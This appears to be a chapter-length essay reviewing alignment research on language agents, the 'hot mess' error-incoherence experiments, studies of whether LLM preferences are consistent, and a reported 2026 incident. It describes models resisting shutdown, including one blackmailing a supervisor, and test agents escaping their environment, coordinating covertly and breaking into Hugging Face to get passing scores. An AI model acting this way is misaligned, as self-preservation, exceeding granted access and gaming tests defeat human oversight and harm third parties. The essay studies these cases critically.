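Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, saw hope in language agents, which developers were already building. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to do its reasoning. It stores its goal as ordinary text, and it makes and revises plans much as a person with that goal would. People can therefore predict its behaviour as they predict one another's, without working out a utility function.

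Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that three problems are easier to handle when an agent uses a language model to pursue a goal written in a text file. The first is reward misspecification, a gap between the objective a system is trained on and the one its developers meant. Developers don't have to turn "keep the office tidy" into a numerical reward if the language model already understands the words. The second is goal misgeneralisation, which becomes less likely because the goal is in the file and doesn't have to emerge from training. The third is opacity. People can read this agent's goal and plans, whereas they can't easily read the goal of a network trained from scratch. The argument doesn't depend on whether the agent has real desires, as long as it behaves as though it does.

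This all depends on the model acting on the text as its authors meant it. Some later experiments suggest that it may not. Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

In another experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of attempts. Explicitly telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else cut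 its rate to 2%.

These results can also support the case for language agents, because plain instructions changed the models' behaviour. Thorstad reports that when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, the resistance disappeared. He thinks much of it came from unclear instructions and, once the instructions were explicit, from a single model. That explanation is fair for the maths experiment but fits the blackmail less well, since it is hard to see which unclear instruction would have called for a threat. In 2026, agents with written tasks also broke into real companies' systems without being asked to.

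A goal stated in plain words can also be too vague for the agent carrying it out. Bengio and colleagues compare avoiding this to writing a law without loopholes, and warn that greater planning ability could magnify a small ambiguity in a safety instruction. A weak agent told to raise sales "without upsetting customers" might send a polite email. A much stronger one could find many ways to mislead customers without upsetting them, because they would never find out.

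An agent that does exactly what its instructions mean will also do so when a criminal gives them. One critic, Yum, concluded that making AI easier to align could do more harm than good, because malicious people would benefit too. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the original claim was only about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI.

Keeping an agent's thinking in readable text may also make it slow. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked whether such agents could compete, and whether the underlying model was secure against attack. Newer models are also trained to produce correct answers, the kind of training that worried Salib and Goldstein. If the reward depends only on the result, a model can get it by using a method that isn't in its written plan. The model may also come to pursue results more strongly than its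 instructions call for, without any change to the file that states its goal.

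## The "hot mess" experiments: are AI errors consistent or scattered?

A model pursuing an unintended result would tend to err in the same direction each time, whereas a muddled model's errors would be scattered. Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to be muddled because people, the smartest creatures we know of, are a "hot mess" of changing goals and self-sabotage. For his 2023 essay, he asked people whether they judged more intelligent things to be more or less coherent. He and several colleagues later measured language models' mistakes.

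### Sixty entities in order

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which gave him 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. Nobody sorted by both, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis.

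One group ranked living creatures, institutions and machine learning models by intelligence, and a second group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Models were also ranked as much less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

The sorters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. This may be because the instructions asked about three things at once: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat fits a single goal better than a person does because it does only one thing. But someone with a career, a family and a garden may pursue all three without undermining any of them. One forum commenter therefore thought the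 survey might largely show that smarter entities can pursue more complicated goals, which wouldn't be surprising.

Sohl-Dickstein raised a similar doubt himself. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and look less so only because we understand fewer of their actions. The same could be true of a superintelligent machine. He called the survey a pilot with suggestive results and proposed that researchers look for better measures. He wrote that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together.

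Even a perfect survey of how coherent different agents are would not show how dangerous they are. Another commenter imagined a young civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, although the worm may well be more coherent.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors, and the work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

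error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, and a clock that is ten minutes fast one day and ten minutes slow the next has variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

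It ranges from 0, when a model that makes errors always gives the same answer, to 1, when its answers vary but average out to the right one.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options, picking the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If the right answer is written as (1, 0, 0, 0), the model's average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Each wrong pick has a squared error of 2, because it puts 1 where there should be 0 and 0 where there should be 1. The average squared error is therefore 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.48, so variance makes up 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8 of the error.

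The same calculation for some other models gives the following scores.

| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, one wrong option 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| Right 70% of the time, each wrong option 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Picks at random from all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Never right, picks at random from the wrong options | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
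| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The nearly perfect model has the highest score, well above a model that guesses blindly. It is rarely wrong, and when it is wrong it always gives the same answer, so a high score is compatible with errors that are few and all alike. If a model only ever makes one kind of mistake on a question, its score is the fraction of the time it is right. The traveller who enters the better prize draw four times and takes the plane ticket the fifth would score 0.8, despite having a perfectly steady preference.

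The score is more informative when two models are equally accurate. At 70% accuracy, a model scores 0.7 if all its mistakes fall on one wrong option and 0.8 if they are spread evenly over three.

A model can also avoid variance by reporting its uncertainty as probabilities. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that reported 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% every time would have no variance and would score 0, although its bias would be the same as in the worked example. The paper's main multiple-choice results use a related measure based on the logarithms of the probabilities, but the squared-error version shows the same broad pattern.

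### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

The experiments used three leading reasoning models of mid-2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as the Qwen3 family, whose weights are public. They therefore don't tell us how the more capable models of 2026 fail. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, a broader set of exam-style questions, from which the researchers took 5,700.
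- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to repair real software. Each attempt could last up to an hour or 250 messages.
- Questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected or having its training objective changed.

Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For the exam questions, the researchers prompted each model with ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers with each set, so the variance comes from differences between prompts as well as chance. As a check, they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini and found that the averages over all questions settled after about 30 answers per question, though the results for a single question might not.

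The most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model spent longer reasoning or acting. This held on every kind of task.

More mistakes don't automatically raise the score, although one forum commenter thought the finding was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are variance. If the 70% model in the table fell to 40%, with its errors still evenly spread, its score would drop from 0.8 to 0.6. Across a set of questions, the score depends on whether the model's wrong answers vary or stay the same. A model that always gets 95 questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the other five scores 0. The finding implies that on tasks that take longer, inconsistent answers account for a larger share of the error.

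To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same in the software tasks.

A second critic, writing on the forum LessWrong, offered an explanation that does not depend on the models. Suppose a short argument can plausibly end only at the right answer or at one tempting wrong answer, while a long argument can plausibly end at any of the four answers. Long attempts will then scatter more widely, no matter who or what makes them. With accuracy fixed at 70%, this alone could raise the score from 0.7 to 0.8. The critic accepted the correlation but denied that it shows anything about how models work.

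Another result in the paper suggests that reasoning itself does not cause scattered errors. When the researchers set the models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So an attempt that happens to run long is a sign of scattered errors, but telling a model to think for longer doesn't seem to produce them. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models allowed to reason for longer are better at going back and correcting themselves, though they could not confirm this from the Qwen3 models' written reasoning.

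Combining several attempts had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. For the 70% model in the table, averaging four independent answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the score from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging 32 would cut the score to 0.11 and the total error to less than a quarter of its original value, and nearly all of the remaining error would be systematic.

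Averaging works for exam questions because the answers have no effect until somebody combines them. An agent can't take an action it has already carried out, such as deleting a database, and average it with 31 others. Hägele and colleagues argue that this will usually make variance build up over a long series of actions, although they expect other kinds of error correction to reduce it. An agent that can notice a slip and try again is much more likely to succeed, as the calculation for a 20-step plan showed.

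When asked a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. Results across the safety questions were noisier than elsewhere, and for the multiple-choice versions the researchers plotted only the sets with noticeable trends, which makes the evidence look clearer than it was. When models answered without multiple-choice options, their answers generally varied more in content after longer reasoning. Sonnet 4 doesn't seem to have a settled view on being disconnected, but its answers don't show what it would do if somebody tried to disconnect it.

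The software tasks show another limit of the measure, which records only whether a program passes each test. A test gets a score of 0.9 if a model's programs pass it in 27 of 30 attempts, and 0.1 if they pass it in three. Two attempts can fail the same test because of different mistakes, and the measure treats them as the same error.

### Are larger models more scattered?

The effect of model size matters more to critics of the paperclip argument than the effect of length. If errors become more scattered as models grow, the most capable systems look less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

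Hägele and colleagues grouped the exam questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the experiment, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), took to reason about them. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. As the models got larger, variance fell faster than bias on the easiest questions, so error-incoherence fell. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so error-incoherence rose. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show one on MMLU. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

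Exam questions don't reveal what goal a model has, so the researchers also built a case in which they knew the goal exactly. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to five million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a valley by taking small steps downhill. The valley had four dimensions and was 50 times as sharply curved in one direction as in another, which makes it harder to descend. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Because the networks always chose their most likely next step, the variance in this experiment came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same one.

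Larger networks followed the right path for longer. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was scattered. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. If this held for advanced AI, that would be good news, because a system would learn the objective its developers intended well before it became a reliable optimiser.

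RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputed this conclusion, arguing that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. The "Hot Mess" paper itself reports that the networks reached a point where they could no longer follow the path and then stalled. Stalling reduces variance, so a stuck network scores as more coherent than one still trying to reach the bottom. Nobody would call the stuck network misaligned, yet the paper introduces bias as the kind of failure that corresponds to misalignment. A co-author replied that the objection was confusing, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. To predict what a more capable system will do, we need to know whether a bias comes from inability, which further training should remove, or from a different aim, which further training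 may not remove.

RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract highlights that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but by his count error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in more experiments than it rose. In one comparison for Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He softened his original claim after a commenter pointed out that the results for the leading models were mixed.

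The author answered that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two were Sohl-Dickstein's opinion survey and the small networks in the valley. The third, which used language models, had mixed results. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that making models larger doesn't reliably make their errors more consistent, but it doesn't show that capable models are becoming less coherent.

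### A misleading word

The word "incoherence" caused much of the dispute. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't hold a thought or a plan together. But a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would have an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue goals contrary to his interests. He added that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. Another commenter gave the example of games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to act unpredictably. Perfect play could look like noise under a measure that compares outcomes across attempts.

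In reply, one author agreed that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also listed two kinds of coherence that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are related to one another.

Consistency within an attempt matters a lot for alignment risk. Suppose developers run the factory's AI 30 times. In 27 runs it fills the order honestly. In one of the other three it seizes a steelworks, in another it empties a bank's accounts, and in the last it blackmails a supplier. If we treat these four outcomes as the options on a question, the AI's error-incoherence is 0.93. Yet in each harmful run, the AI could be pursuing a single plan skilfully and at length.

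An author defended the measure's relevance in a later reply, arguing that if a model's error is nearly all variance, any unintended goals it pursues will differ between copies and over time, which is a much better position. The argument is sound for separate copies, because a thousand copies would find it much harder to combine against people if each had a different bad plan than if they all shared one. It is weaker for a single copy over time, because the experiments compared the results of separate attempts and did not test how long an agent kept to a mistaken aim within a single attempt.

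RobertM also objected that the paper largely assumes away an AI that conceals its goal. The author replied that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. This would be true if the tests included cases where the AI acted on its real goal. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would answer the test questions well, so its hidden goal would add almost nothing to its measured bias, and its remaining errors might be ordinary noise.

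One commenter argued that the paper had more merit than its critics allowed. If a powerful AI has learned how to get almost anything done but has picked up the wrong objective, it should fail consistently, because it knows the best way to achieve that objective and has little reason to choose anything else. An AI that picked a new objective at random every day would keep abandoning its own projects, which would be odd for such a capable system. Scattered errors in powerful models would therefore count against the idea that their abilities have advanced further than their alignment. The commenter considered the existing results evidence for this, though "extremely weak evidence".

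How far the results extend to superintelligence depends partly on whether the split between bias and variance can be predicted over such a large increase in capability, which is still unknown. The author pointed out that the rate at which models' overall error falls with size has often carried over from toy systems to very large ones, and trusted measurements of this kind more than thought experiments. But the successful predictions have mostly been about how much error a model makes.

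Hägele and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for expecting scattered errors. A language model produces text or actions one step at a time, and only a tiny fraction of all possible systems of that kind optimise for a fixed goal. RobertM quoted a rebuttal, generated by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training has produced those. He added that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. The author accepted the point about English and said that every useful property takes work, including alignment. The author added that companies try to reduce the total error and pay no particular attention to how it divides between consistent and scattered errors. The two positions are compatible, since a model that goes from 70% to 99% accuracy may have a higher error-incoherence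 than before while being far better at whatever it is trying to do.

The authors revised the paper and its blog post after the criticism. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the earlier wording, in which models that reason for longer become more incoherent. The revised abstract says that their failures become more incoherent, and it calls the measure "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The blog post's statement that scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" became one about errors. One of the authors apologised for putting the post together too hastily. The revisions narrowed the forecast less than they narrowed the description of what the researchers had measured. Both versions of the abstract predict that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents and are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The blog post's example is an AI that intends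 to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### When the training goal is wrong

The most important qualification is one that Hägele and colleagues make themselves. Bias can come from two places. A model may fail to do what its training rewarded, or the developers may have misspecified the reward. In symbols, the total bias is

bias = bias from imperfect learning + bias from misspecification.

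As a model becomes more capable, its variance and its bias from imperfect learning should both shrink towards zero. Its bias from misspecification need not shrink, because a model that perfectly learns a mistaken objective will still pursue that objective.

Suppose a model starts with a variance of 0.84, a bias of 0.3 from imperfect learning and a bias of 0.1 from misspecification. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, so its total error is 1 and its error-incoherence is 0.84. Now suppose that each new generation cuts the variance to a hundredth and the bias from imperfect learning to a tenth:

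| Generation | Variance | Total bias | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.84 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Second | 0.0084 | 0.13 | 0.0253 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.000084 | 0.103 | 0.0107 | 0.008 |

The third model makes about a hundredth of the original error, and nearly all of its remaining error comes from consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Someone who measured only the first model would have concluded that its errors were mostly scattered.

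Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, since an exam question has a right answer and a valley has a lowest point. They worry that misspecification would dominate where the training objective is poor, so they recommend more work on it and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend.

This largely doesn't affect Bostrom's original story, because his paperclip maximiser gets its goal from a mistake by its programmers. The experiments are more directly relevant to goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the model learns the wrong goal. Even if scattered errors made goal misgeneralisation less likely, developers could still accidentally train a capable model towards the wrong goal.

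How soon misspecification would cause more errors than variance depends on the tasks people give AI. Variance is likely to remain large on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, and developers tend to assign harder tasks as models improve. On routine tasks, a capable model makes fewer random errors, so a flaw in its training objective would cause a larger share of its errors.

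## Do language models have consistent preferences?

Hägele and colleagues could measure errors without knowing a model's preferences because exam questions have right answers. Researchers studying preferences have no right answers to compare against, so they can only ask a model to choose many times and check whether its choices are consistent with each other.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* and found that larger models made more consistent choices. Their results are the main experimental challenge to the critics' premise that real AI systems are not strongly rational.

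They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the options so that a habit of picking "A" would cancel out. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to test this way, so a program selected pairs that the model seemed to value about equally and that had come up least often.

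### From choices to utilities

Suppose a model chooses between a horse, a kayak and $10, with these invented results:

- It picks the horse over the kayak 84% of the time.
- It picks the kayak over the $10 69% of the time.
- It picks the horse over the $10 93% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies around an average from one answer to the next. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

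P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much it varies, and Φ is the function that turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability.

If each variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1. The first result then puts the horse 1 point above the kayak, because Φ(1) is 0.84, and the second puts the kayak 0.5 points above the $10. The horse should therefore be 1.5 points above the $10, and the model should pick it 93% of the time. It does, so the utilities 1.5, 0.5 and 0 explain all three results, even though the model's choices are noisy.

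If the model had instead picked the $10 over the horse 70% of the time, its preferences would be circular, like the fruit trader's, and no set of utilities would match all three majority choices. Researchers can therefore test for consistency by checking how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

### What changed as models grew

The fit improved steadily with model size. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of more complete preferences.

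To look for circular preferences, they took three outcomes at random and calculated the probability that the model's choices among them would form a circle. The probability fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that tossed a coin for every pair would score 25%, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. A model that answered every pair firmly but arbitrarily would also score 25%, so decisiveness alone can't explain the result. Even the model in the horse example, which has perfectly consistent average utilities, would produce a circle about 9% of the time because of noise.

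They tested expected utility by including lotteries among the outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. On average, the gap between the utility a model gave a lottery and the lottery's expected utility was smaller in larger models. The same was true when models had to judge the odds themselves, with a correlation of about −0.68 between a model's MMLU score and the size of the gap. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

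Finally, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman later repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models and narrower lists, such as lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

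### When a model may decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but answered "No preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that included that option.

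Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such a preference when asked while its choices revealed one. Similarly, an employer may sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter and still hire mostly people from their own country. So GPT-4o's neutral answers could reflect training to say the proper thing. But if its preference disappears whenever it can decline to choose, an exchange rate of ten to one is a poor guide to what it would do.

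Mazeika and colleagues also argue that when a model picks "A" whichever order the options come in, it is showing indifference that it isn't allowed to state. GPT-4o always picked "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when the offer fell to $1,000. Averaging the two orders counts the $3,000 case as an even split, and this improved the fit for many models.

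This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from incomplete preferences, like those of the agent with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Offering $3,001 instead of $3,000 would help tell them apart. Being more decisive in forced choices is therefore weak evidence of completeness.

The way a survey question is presented can also change a model's answer. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that reordering the answer options in a survey made models' responses inconsistent.

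Mazeika and colleagues had also translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and relabelled the options. The rankings given by GPT-4o and its smaller version remained strongly correlated. Both sets of results could be right, because a list that runs from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000 will produce a high correlation even if many outcomes in the middle change places. Mazeika and colleagues also always offered two options, whereas survey scales give a model more ways to vary its answer.

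### The better version that loses

A subtler test is whether improving an option ever makes a model less likely to choose it. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 sets after checking that the order was clear, then had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers version five to version four should choose version five at least as often against the same alternative.

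The models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average when they compared versions of the same outcome directly. When they compared each version with an outside alternative instead, their choices followed the whole order in only 59.5% of cases, ranging from 10.1% for a model without the usual training as an assistant to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched off.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips were independent, about an 8% chance of a dip at each of the six steps would produce the average result. But a model that never changes its choice passes automatically. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little from version to version, which may partly explain its high score.

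Size did not reliably help. The table gives the share of cases in which three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed the whole order.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made a large difference in this family but lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning off, models followed the whole order in about 40% of cases involving religion or personal freedom and 68% of those involving life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from, in which case this part of their inconsistency would not be random.

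These findings are compatible with a model having few circular preferences among 500 varied outcomes, because a model can reliably prefer a horse to $10 and still be inconsistent about small improvements to the horse.

### Do stated preferences predict conduct?

Choosing between two sentences has no consequences for a model, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, and more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67).

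Some of that trend came from weaker models that favoured the option in a particular position. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and a second, rank-based measure no longer showed a statistically clear trend. In a similar experiment with tasks from different occupations, removing such models left little sign of a trend. Wang and colleagues still prefer the full results because they regard a strong position habit as incoherent whatever its cause, whereas Mazeika and colleagues would treat the same habit as indifference and average it out.

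The models also had preferences that their developers probably didn't intend. They chose the shorter of two jobs more often when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Wang and colleagues don't know where these preferences came from, because they could not test versions of the models from before assistant training. But an agent that tends to avoid unwelcome truths could mislead its users even if it is nothing like a maximiser.

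A language model can prefer an outcome without working harder for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece was written for preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The work didn't reliably improve in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

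Urging the models to make an effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. So aversion to harm affected the models' work, but their finer rankings apparently did not.

This is good evidence against assuming that a fitted utility function is a goal the model pursues. The preferences could still be real, since a translator might care which charity receives a prize yet translate equally well for either. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

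A language model's choices may be a better guide to its preferences than its statements are. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

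Models can also be inconsistent when judging what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments of a person's preferences about flights, flats and hotels, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. This is only weak evidence about the models' own preferences, but an assistant that relied on such judgments might make inconsistent bookings for that person.

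### Forecasting an approximately rational agent

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines mathematically whether anyone can predict what a language model will do if it is only roughly consistent. In the paper, an observer has watched an AI act in one setting and wants to predict what it will do in another. The AI has an internal model of how the world works and picks the action that this model rates best. The observer sees the AI's actions and their results, but not the internal model.

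The observer can rule out an action only if some alternative beats it in every internal model that fits the observations. If the AI is perfectly rational, any lead is enough. If it is only approximately rational, it may not reliably distinguish between options of similar value, so the lead has to exceed some margin, λ:

smallest possible value of (utility of the alternative − utility of the action) > λ.

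Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and every internal model that fits the evidence assigns an honest plan a utility at least 0.15 higher than a fraudulent one. The observer can rule out fraud if λ is 0.05 but not if λ is 0.2, even though the AI prefers honesty in both cases. Weak rationality can therefore make good behaviour harder to guarantee.

For the AI with an order for a million paperclips, another recount was worth about a billionth, and access to a steelworks was worth 0.8. With a λ of 0.01, we could predict that the AI would take the steelworks unless it had another way to do nearly as well, but not whether it would recount.

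This forecast requires us to know what the AI wants and how it thinks the world works. In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI knows exactly how two treatments affect its patients, but then has to treat people who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Under one internal model that fits all its past behaviour, the first treatment is better by 0.4, and under another, the second is better by 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI's past behaviour rules out nothing if the AI knows that its surroundings have changed in some unspecified way.

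### Which kind of weak rationality?

The evidence supports the premise that present models are weakly rational, most clearly in the sense that their preferences shift with context. The answer scale, the wording and the presence of a neutral option can all change which outcomes a model appears to prefer. But these experiments mostly compare separate conversations rather than track preferences within one. When Mazeika and colleagues added more and more software material to a prompt, GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes hardly changed. This is some evidence against rapid drift, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent works towards its own plan for days.

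There is also good evidence that models' choices are noisy, particularly between options they value about equally, and the noise seems to decline as models improve. The evidence for circular preferences is weaker. Large models rarely show them across varied outcomes, and the inconsistencies that Ajayi and colleagues found are mostly local.

Most of the experiments forced models to choose, so we have little evidence on whether models have incomplete preferences. Limited search is also hard to assess, because a model that is given both options doesn't have to think of either. The largest models didn't name their highest-rated option in up to 40% of the open questions, but they might have either overlooked it or chosen noisily.

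None of this shows that greater consistency would make a model more dangerous. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can't trust an agent whose choices in one situation can't be used to predict its choices in another, so they see coherent values as necessary for safety. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues also trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that the training reduced its political bias and generalised to new questions.

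Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models objected more to losing their strongest preferences. They say this doesn't show that present models resist such changes. But if a more capable model did act on this objection, consistency would preserve its good values and also make its bad ones harder to correct.

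## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In the preference experiments, a model picks between two sentences and doesn't have to act on its choice, so the results are little evidence of what it would do over several days of work. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing worked for days and, without being asked to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets.

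### The July intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag, and under its instructions it had to use one particular weakness to do so. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. It left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the most the models could do.

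*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

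According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out of their test environment, obtained passwords and some internal data from Hugging Face, and downloaded four private collections of code. The report suggests they did this because they could not solve some of their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task could have said so and stopped, but many looked for a way to get a passing score anyway.

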